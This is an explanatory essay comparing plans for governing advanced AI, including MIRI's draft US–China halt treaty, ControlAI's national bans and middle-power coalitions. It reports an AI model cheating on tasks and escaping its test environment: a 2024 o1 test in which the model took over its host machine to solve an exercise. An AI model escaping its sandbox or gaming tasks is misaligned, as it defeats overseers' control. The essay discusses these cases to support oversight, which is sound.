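# Transition strategies for advanced AI: who must act, what to do about those who refuse, and in what order to proceed

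## The three questions a transition strategy answers

A transition strategy is a plan for the period between present AI and superintelligence, AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. It sets out who must act, what they must do and in what order. Some strategies aim to reach superintelligence safely, while others aim to halt development, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) lists the main families of proposal: tight regulation and licensing by governments, early help for those who defend against AI misuse, a joint international project, a race to stay ahead while slowing rivals, and a ban on superintelligence until the world is ready for it.

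A forecast differs from a strategy because it doesn't include a plan of action. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one number, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that line produces a forecast, but no guidance on what to do. A single policy isn't a strategy either, because the same policy can serve different plans. An export control on AI chips can serve a plan to keep the United States ahead of China, but Scher and colleagues include one in a plan under which both countries stop. The control becomes part of a strategy once its backers explain what it is for and what comes after it.

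### Who acts, who stays outside, and what comes first

Plans differ most visibly in who must act. Some require action only from one company's management, others from a national legislature, and others from both the US and Chinese governments. Each additional party whose consent a plan requires can block it by refusing.

Every plan also has to deal with non-compliers, meaning any actors who do not follow its rules. Suppose several housemates share a cleaning rota. One never agrees to it and says so, which makes him an open refuser. Another agrees but ticks off jobs she has not done, which makes her a secret violator. A third does his share until spring and then announces that he is quitting, which makes him a withdrawing party. The last two are cases of defection, which means breaking off cooperation, openly or secretly, for one's own advantage.

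The house cannot treat them alike. It can bargain with the open refuser or put pressure on him, because everyone knows where he stands. To catch the secret violator it needs verification, the means by which each party checks that the others keep the rules without having to trust them. The housemate who withdraws keeps whatever he gained while he belonged. With AI, the secret violator would be a state that signs an agreement and runs a covert project, which is secret AI development on undeclared compute. (Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, or the amount of calculation they perform.)

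Two proposals use threats against actors who don't comply. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage a rival's destabilising AI project. Under Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), each party to a deal can destroy the other's compute if the other breaks the deal.

Order matters because some measures work only when others are already in place. Inspectors cannot check a limit on training before they know where the chips are. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, sophisticated checks built into the chips themselves would take a few years to develop and spread, so a verification regime would have to begin with cruder methods, such as self-reporting by developers or audit trails that are hard to falsify. A bad order can also do harm. If a government stops large training runs while chip factories keep working, it lets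 an overhang of unused compute or methods build up, which would allow a sudden jump in capability if the restraint ended.

### The companies and the chips

The plans start from the fact that very few firms make the hardware. Chips designed by Nvidia account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Manufacturing is even more concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

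Ownership of AI chips is slightly less concentrated than their manufacture. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in Epoch AI's figures for early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies, so a government that wanted to limit them could act through those companies.

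This is why so many plans try to control compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but large data centres are hard to hide, and a supplier can refuse to deliver chips. Computation can also be counted, so lawmakers can write a FLOP threshold, a legal limit stated as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

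Developers can get around the chokepoints. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that a developer can rent capacity in a country with looser rules. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's chips now supply more of China's AI compute than Nvidia's do, measured by rated speed, so a regime that relied only on American suppliers would miss much of China's compute.

The list of companies that train the most capable models is also short. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it at "a handful". *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. A plan that relies on persuading companies one at a time would have to persuade far more of them in China.

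### How far apart the developers are

A lead is the time by which one developer or state is ahead of the next. Between American companies, it is weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, from Epoch AI's index, that the top-ranked model has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Some of those changes were between models from the same company (Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3-pro straight after o3), so a company's lead lasts somewhat longer than a model's.

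People who compare chatbots' answers side by side only slightly prefer one leading model over another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that in March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on the Arena leaderboard, which turns such votes into chess-style ratings. Under the chess formula, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time.

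Public models may understate the real lead, though. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that the leading companies have stronger systems they haven't released, including some they consider too sensitive to release. A Meta employee told Axios that the company still feels behind.

Estimates of China's lag behind the United States are usually given in months, but they differ. In Epoch AI's comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026 and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda and notes that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese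 model from June 2026, similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months.

Estimates of the gap have since moved in opposite directions. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, but that percentage can't be converted into time. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could reach nine months. Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese firms renting chips elsewhere in Asia, and American companies had become better at blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The nine-month figure is a journalist's forecast and deserves less weight than the measured figures.

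Open-weight models have parameters that anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall them afterwards. These models have lagged the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, slightly more than at the last measurement in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lag on cyber skills was longer, at six to seven months in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the two gaps overlap heavily.

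These figures are not precise to the month. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to a gap of 8 index points, but at 14 points a year the frontier takes nearly seven months to climb that far. Since two readings of the same index differ by three months, a similar difference between two sources means little. The plans can still rely on the rough size of the gaps, which is several weeks between leading American models and about half a year between those and the best Chinese and open-weight models.

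### AI that does AI research

Six months could bring much more AI progress than it does now if there is an intelligence explosion, which is very fast progress that occurs when AI systems do the AI research themselves. At present people think up new training methods, run the experiments and build the next model, with growing help from AI. Once AI systems could do all of that, a developer could run thousands of copies day and night to produce a better model, which would in turn be a better researcher. Scher and colleagues think this could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and they cite median forecasts between 2028 and 2033 for when AI automates AI research. Progress might still be slow if experiments kept needing more chips than anyone had.

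Signs that AI research is being automated have made planning more urgent. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of the coding agents (AI systems that write and test software largely on their own) used by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling roughly every month. That pace cannot last, since twelve monthly doublings would multiply the sum by about 4,000. Spending also measures how much researchers use the agents, not how much faster the research goes. The Decoder notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their models already speed up their own research, but these are the companies' own claims.

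If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, and a rival that far behind might never catch up. Chip-based verification takes years to build, so work on it would have to be under way before AI began to speed up research this way.

### The fear of slowing alone

Suppose the head of an AI company believes the danger is real. If she slows down and her competitors do not, the dangerous system arrives a few weeks later from someone she trusts less, and her company has lost its customers and its influence. Her competitors can reason the same way about her, so they all carry on, even though all of them may prefer that everyone slow down. This is a collective action problem, a term Scher and colleagues apply to the developers who do worry about catastrophe. Their example is Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he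 believed it would happen without him.

States face the same problem over a longer period. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China agreed to stop but there was no global enforcement, the next actor might catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country. Others see a close race as a reason not to slow down. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

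How hard the problem is depends on what the actors want. An actor who is willing to stop if the others do needs proof that they have stopped, and good verification may be enough. An actor who would most like to keep racing while the others stop also needs to fear a penalty. An actor who sees no great danger doesn't want a general slowdown, so neither proof nor coordination would move them until someone changed their mind about the danger.

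### Three standards for judging a plan

Writers on these plans disagree about three standards. One is feasibility, meaning whether the actors a plan names could and would adopt it. A plan that requires little of anyone is easy to adopt, but for the same reason it may collapse as soon as one actor defects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates light-touch regulation as easy to implement, because it is the default, but untenable.

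A plan is stable under defection if it still works after someone refuses, cheats or leaves. Inspections and penalties strict enough to work against a determined cheat may be too strict for any government to accept. The institute favours an internationally coordinated halt and rates its risks of war, misuse and loss of control over AI as low, but concedes that it would be difficult to implement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates threats of sabotage in nearly the opposite way, since they need only limited cooperation but have "ambiguous stability" and could escalate. These ratings are one camp's judgement, and supporters of the other plans would rate them differently.

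Path dependence is the way early steps make some later choices easier and others harder or impossible. A plan can be popular and remain stable for years while making the next step impossible. For example, a government that lets companies publish the weights of increasingly strong models requires nothing difficult of anyone. But if those models can help with AI research, each release increases the number of actors able to work at the frontier, and a later pause would need the agreement of all of them.

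## A worldwide halt led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours an internationally coordinated halt. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on its Technical Governance Team published a detailed draft agreement under which the United States and China would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence and then bring in every other country. People could keep using today's AI systems, but the halt on more capable ones would last until superintelligence was safe to build, which might take decades.

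In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an earlier treaty, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, whose main provision was a ban on using more than an agreed amount of computation to develop an AI system. Scher and colleagues combine such a cap with control over the world's AI chips and over research. Their draft has fifteen articles, and they cite precedents for most of them, largely from arms control.

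### Why stop now, and why everyone must

The case for making a halt the first step begins with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to do this for a superintelligence and that companies are not on course to find out in time. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions of numbers that determine a modern model's behaviour, rather than engineers writing that behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will act in a situation unlike its training. Companies already fail at easier versions of the problem. Users can trick current models into giving answers developers tried to block, and the models sometimes cheat on assigned tasks.

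The size of the danger is disputed. The paper uses a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure it attributes to many experts, and argues that even this would justify a halt, because governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent far less likely accidents. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task, but most did not go that high.

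The argument for halting early, even for someone who is unsure that the danger is near, is that a later halt would be harder to enforce. Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so they could train a dangerous one before governments act. A ban on training would then come too late, and governments would also have to control inference, the running of existing models, which would take more intrusive monitoring. Each year of waiting also puts more chips in more places.

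A halt also has to cover everyone, because alignment might take decades. An American pause might gain only six months, and a US–China pause without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. Those two estimates measure only the time needed to reach today's frontier, and the authors say they don't know how much further away superintelligence is. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer, since leaders could always end it early.

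Some AI companies hope to save time by having AI systems do the alignment research. OpenAI set up a team to do this but later disbanded it, and Anthropic has one. Scher and colleagues think the plan might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today. They worry that an AI system weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, and that one strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. The two sides disagree about whether any system could be both capable enough and safe, and so far neither can prove its case.

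### Two governments, each with a veto

An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would act only when its members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the registers of chips, review training plans and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its head could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. Each government would also use its own intelligence services to check the other, so neither would have to rely on the body's findings.

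The small council makes the agreement's rules easier to change, because few parties have to consent. A closely related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It sets the same training limits but gives enforcement to a new international agency with a larger council of fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, the treaty's members would elect the other ten, and most decisions would need only a majority.

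The difference matters most when a council member is the suspect. Suppose American intelligence reported a hidden data centre in China and the United States asked for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, a majority of the fifteen members could order the visit, and China would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. In the two-member version, China would first have to approve the inspection of its own site. The same rule would probably let China block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. The United States would then have only its own intelligence and its right to act alone. So for the two leading powers, the agreement relies less on its procedures than on each side's fear of what the other would do.

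### What developers could still train

The agreement would limit training runs by the number of operations they use. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list, which would stop developers from using a permitted run to test new ones. Runs below 10²² would not need permission. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴.

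Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the legal maximum. Under the agreement, OpenAI could keep running GPT-4 but could not train another model on that scale, and any further training of GPT-4 could use at most half a percent of the original total. The limit would also rule out training some smaller models from scratch, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* puts about 30 above 10²⁵, with GPT-4 the first. Nobody can recall models with open weights, so the agreement restricts further training of old models and leaves people free to use them.

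The proposal deliberately sets the cap below the frontier, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and it treats a limit that is too high as much worse than one that is too low. It compares the cap to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits on warships so low that the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of them. The 10²² limit is meant to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach it, two years to reach 10²⁴, and about forty years to repeat the training of GPT-4.

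### Finding and watching the chips

No one would be allowed to keep more than sixteen H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Owners of larger clusters would have to declare them. Big data centres could stay in place and in private hands, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

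Scher and colleagues argue that governments would need to hunt for old chips even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, however small a share of the total they make up. They also wouldn't rely on owners to report their chips, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some.

The search would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and the quickest to misuse. The authors' timetable runs as follows:

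| Size of cluster (H100s or equivalent) | Time it would need to reach 10²⁴ operations | When monitoring or registration is due |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | just over a day | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

For most cluster sizes, the deadline falls at about the time a cluster could finish an illegal run. The very largest could finish one before inspectors were able to start work, so governments would need to have people ready beforehand. The text of the agreement is stricter than the timetable, because it gives each country 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. The search for the smallest ones is evidently expected to take longer.

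Inspectors could find large data centres by their electricity use. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much as a small city. Inspectors could visit every site with that much demand, including aluminium smelters, which someone might have converted into data centres. For smaller clusters they would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers. According to the paper, the search would probably become quite difficult below about 100 chips. By the paper's estimate, smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

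Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory. A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also limit total production to keep any country from stockpiling chips for use after leaving the agreement.

Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips were doing. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does. A data centre with slow cables could therefore answer users' questions but not train a large model. It is less clear whether such checks would catch a determined government, but the agreement would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

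### The limits would loosen as methods improve

A fixed limit on computation weakens each year if researchers keep improving their methods. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so after one year at that rate a developer could train an equally capable model with 10²⁴ and stay within the law. After a little over four years, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²², and anyone with sixteen undeclared chips could train it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. According to one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

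The proposal would also restrict research on general training methods that make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways to spread training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Officials would ban some of this work outright and supervise the rest. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The technical body would also test newly trained models and lower the limits if the models proved more capable than expected.

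Few people can do frontier research, which makes a ban more practical than it sounds. By one estimate, the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments would interview these researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did after the Cold War to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

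But the pool of researchers extends beyond those companies, since about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The authors concede that a few researchers exploring a new approach on ordinary computers would be hard to detect. Their answer therefore works only as well as the research ban does. If the ban slowed progress without stopping it, the limits would have to keep falling until they covered home computers. The authors doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

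The agreement also assumes that existing models can't do much of the forbidden research themselves. In August 2025 the authors judged that this still seemed true. But if the leading companies are right that their models now speed up their own research, inspectors would have to watch how people use existing models, the intrusive control that an early halt was meant to avoid.

### Refusers, cheats and leavers

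Members would offer inducements to countries that refuse to join before threatening them. Only members could own large clusters or make AI chips, so a country that wanted an AI industry would have a reason to sign. Members could also offer newcomers security benefits and access to computing facilities. They would use export controls against countries that stayed out, refusing by default to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Those countries could still rent monitored chips in a member country, although members could end that too. If these measures failed, members would impose economic sanctions.

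Taiwan needs separate treatment because its diplomatic status is contested and TSMC makes most advanced chips there. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it is not a party.

A member suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the answer didn't satisfy the complainant, the Council could help settle the matter or approve a challenge inspection. If it found a violation, it could impose closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions".

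These actions include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying a data centre by military force. They could target members or non-members, and a single member with credible evidence could act without the Council's permission. The draft describes them as a last resort after trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it allows a government to skip those steps in an emergency. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not annex territory. The Council would review the attack afterwards.

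The authors spell all this out because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one and written limits make abuse less likely. They point to Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In those cases, much stronger states attacked a country without nuclear weapons. Members of the agreement would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but that promise would not bind a nuclear-armed state outside the agreement.

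A member could leave after giving twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the others could still take protective actions against it. The authors know of little precedent for such strict terms, and they acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. If the United States or China left, only the other would have much power to make it comply. The authors mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's data centres.

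### The price of a halt

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would have substantial drawbacks. The world would go without the benefits of more capable AI, whereas a verified slowdown such as Plan S would keep some of them by letting development continue. The United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could expose commercial and military secrets, and the AI industry and financial markets would lose money. Scher and colleagues also call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and accept them only because they see no other way to stop AI from improving.

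Governments could also misuse their new powers to watch data centres and track researchers. The authors accept this but think the present course is more dangerous. Without a halt, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government help, and between one and ten people to end up controlling it. This comparison will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is coming fairly soon. To anyone who doubts that, a halt would mean accepting new surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

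Other people might object that the agreement is too lenient because it leaves the chips in existence. A government that broke the agreement could quickly start an illegal training run, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if all chips and chip factories were gone. The proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and it relies on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to deter violations, though it acknowledges that this may fail. Leaders might one day have to choose between letting a covert project reach superintelligence first and abandoning the agreement to build it themselves.

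### Building up to the agreement

Neither government would sign such an agreement today, so Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to one, as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. In stage one, the United States and China exchange promises that require little sacrifice. Their leaders jointly rule out certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and elections. This builds trust and extends their 2024 agreement restricting AI control over nuclear weapons. Both countries also begin to track chips and fund verification research, because the later limits depend on this work.

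In stage two, the United States and China open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other before major training runs. These measures are meant to keep either side from mistaking rapid progress for preparation for an attack. The reports also give other countries a standard form to copy when they join.

In stage three the two governments negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking how chips are used, so that they have working methods when the limits take effect. Stage four puts the full agreement into force. In stage five the world uses the time to work on alignment and on dangers such as mass unemployment and concentrated power, and in stage six it applies the solutions and builds superintelligence. The plan leaves open what would justify that last step. Its suggested conditions are a record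 of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring.

Nothing limits training during the first three stages, so someone may train a dangerous model before stage four. The authors themselves warn of this risk when they argue against waiting. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft advises against starting with smaller steps that leave AI research running, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer until it is too late. MIRI, by contrast, doesn't expect governments to go straight to a full agreement and presents the stages as a plausible route. It thinks a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could speed up the process.

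Some of the preparation needs no treaty. Scher and colleagues sort their immediate steps by purpose, but it is usually clear who would have to take them. The US government would put a single body led by the White House in charge of AI strategy, have a team assess new models, and start work on chips that can report their location. AI companies would tell officials about important advances before the public, so that the government was not caught unprepared, and would guard their systems better against theft. Washington and Beijing would set up hotlines, and countries with large AI sectors would share the locations of their main data centres. Public and private funders would pay for trials with satellite images and train verification specialists, since there are too few to staff an inspectorate. Scher and colleagues also ask governments not to build secret data centres, because each one would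 make a later agreement harder to reach.

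## Halts that begin with national laws or with middle powers

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted could not take effect until Washington and Beijing both signed it. Other planners want willing governments to start sooner, either with national laws or with a coalition of middle powers, meaning states with real economic weight but no serious chance of building superintelligence themselves.

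### Twenty years of national prohibitions

In October 2024, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan by its founder Andrea Miotti and co-authors. In Phase 0, governments pass laws to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, they set up international institutions so that rivalry doesn't weaken those laws. In Phase 2, scientists work out how to build transformative AI that would change the economy enormously but stay under human control.

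Miotti explained the 20-year figure in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. By the plan's estimate, superintelligence is three to 15 years away, so a 20-year ban would outlast the whole range. He also thinks governments might need most of that time to build new institutions and a basic science of AI. With a fixed number, the drafters have to ask whether each measure would hold for 20 years, not just whether it would help a little.

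National regulators would do most of the work in Phase 0. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes giving this job to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up. The regulators would enforce four prohibitions:

- Nobody may build an AI system that surpasses humans at general tasks.
- AI systems may not improve other AI systems. Miotti would apply this to models that developers grow through training, not to ordinary hand-written software. An engineer could use AI to transcribe a meeting about the next model, but GPT-4 could not do much of the work on GPT-5.
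- AI systems may not be able to break out of the environment in which their developers run them. Miotti's example is a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model. A fault had made a hacking exercise impossible, and the model gained control of the machine hosting it, started a new environment and solved the exercise there.
- Nobody may build an "unbounded" system, one whose developer can't show in advance that it won't do certain dangerous things. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, would pass easily because it does nothing else.

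Miotti treats the bans on self-improvement and escape as the basis for his other limits, since a system that could improve itself or escape might undo all of them. But the ban on self-improvement has probably become harder to impose since 2024, because a regulator would have to take away a tool that leading developers say they already use in their research.

The ban on unbounded systems has a timing problem, because the science that would let developers predict a general model's abilities comes only in Phase 2. Miotti thinks developers could already set some bounds, for example by proving that a model's training data contained no chemistry. A strict regulator might still bar most of today's chatbots.

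Under ControlAI's scheme, models that broke none of the four prohibitions could still need a licence. A developer would need one to use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training outright. A data centre would need one to run at more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, roughly the output of 100 H100 chips. Companies building applications on a licensed model would need a third kind, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the application made the model much more capable.

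The two numerical limits work together, because a data centre just under its limit, running at full capacity, would take more than three years to reach 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who wanted to train a large model without a licence would have to find more chips or wait. Miotti makes a similar argument for capping the size of every data centre, and compares the delay to nuclear "breakout time", the time a country would need to make a bomb after deciding to break its promises.

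Better methods could still make a small training run dangerous. Miotti therefore proposes that governments test models against remote workers. A model that outperformed them would count as over the limit, however little computation its training took. A regulator could revoke an offender's licences, delete its models and pursue criminal charges.

### An inspectorate and a shared laboratory

A government that passed these laws would soon wonder why it was holding back its own companies while others raced ahead. ControlAI's answer, in Phase 1, is for governments to create an International AI Safety Commission, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to track computing power and check that each country enforced the rules. Governments would also watch one another, sanction violators and stop the most dangerous models from spreading. Miotti argues that stopping the spread early protects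 privacy, because dangerous AI in every house would require far more surveillance than dangerous AI kept in a few buildings.

Sanctions discourage countries from breaking the rules, but countries also need a reason to join. The plan therefore offers them a shared laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). It would do research too risky for private companies, under the kind of security governments use for defence projects, and members would receive the results that proved safe. The podcast's host asked why a country like Nigeria should expect to benefit, since the same discovery can often do both good and harm. Miotti conceded that GUARD might have to share some results only with member governments. Nigeria would then have to trust the laboratory's judgement about what was safe to share.

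This order of steps could cause problems in China. Phase 0 relies on regulators who are independent of politicians, which is unrealistic in a one-party state. Local officials also have reasons to protect companies that bring in investment. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions until the central government sent its own inspectors. China's civil nuclear industry is a more hopeful precedent, because international inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies that answer to the Party. But *A Narrow Path* introduces international inspection and shared benefits only in Phase 1, and a government that saw little reason to pass strict laws in Phase 0 might never reach Phase 1.

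Scientists would do most of the work in Phase 2. Miotti wants them to find a way to measure intelligence, as earlier scientists did for temperature. Engineers could then predict what a system would be able to do and how it might fail before they built it. They could leave a safety margin, as they do with bridges, and stop short of superintelligence. This work comes last because it needs time, which the world will have only if the bans hold and countries are no longer racing.

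The idea of a single international project is older than GUARD. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a multinational consortium called MAGIC. It would enforce a global compute cap like the one in their draft treaty, study how to control very powerful AI and prepare for emergencies. Companies working somewhat below the cap would have to supply positive evidence that their experiments were safe. Some people would also let such a consortium train models above the cap. Sharing a project reduces the pressure to race, but critics reply that nobody knows how to train such models safely, and that one could escape from an international laboratory just as it could from OpenAI's.

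It also puts a great deal of power in one place. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organisation that would keep most frontier compute in a few secure facilities and could cut off anyone who used it dangerously. To stop the organisation from abusing this power, member states would have collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, could intervene on their own.

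A smaller group would be easier to assemble. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) combines national regulation, an international inspectorate and an agreement on advanced chips with a joint project led by the United States and limited to its allies. But China's leaders would probably see that project as an attempt to win the AI race.

### A coalition without the superpowers

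A middle power can't outbuild the United States or China or make either of them stop. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a country may be left with the "Vassal's Wager", in which it allies itself with one superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty. The bet also fails if the superpower loses control of its AI. The paper proposes that middle powers instead band together, at first without either superpower, and press everyone else to accept a verification system such as the one in MIRI's draft.

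The coalition would have no fixed list of founders. Its members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-member countries and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member moved on to more dangerous research, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

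The treaty would specify in advance which research triggered which penalty, so that every government knew the limits. Members would also act at the same time, so a superpower that wanted to retaliate would have to spread its retaliation across all of them rather than single one out.

How much these penalties would hurt depends on who joined the coalition. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC are both based in places that might count as middle powers. A coalition that included both could cut off most of the supply of new advanced chips, though American companies would keep the chips they already own. Without the two companies, the coalition's main leverage would be access to its markets. Taiwan relies on American support against China, so it would be a surprising founder.

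Some analysts give these countries very different advice. An article in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects American companies to build superintelligence and describes a scenario in which the United States produces 99% of the world's output. It argues that the United States needs middle powers to beat China, and recommends that they help while using that need as leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) has the more modest goal of keeping middle powers from depending entirely on either superpower. It identifies industrial and physical AI as their most realistic opening, since they can build on their strength in manufacturing.

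Forethought's advice suits a government that trusts the United States both to keep control of superintelligence and to share the gains. If a government doubts that the United States could control superintelligence, it has little to gain from helping, however good the terms it is offered.

Amadori and colleagues concede that the coalition would have to form early. Leaders who believed that superintelligence was within reach might accept even total isolation for a chance at permanent dominance. The coalition could then only make military threats against a nuclear-armed state. Washington could also offer members separate deals, or threaten them one at a time, long before that point. The treaty could include heavy penalties for leaving, but members would probably stay only if their leaders really feared superintelligence.

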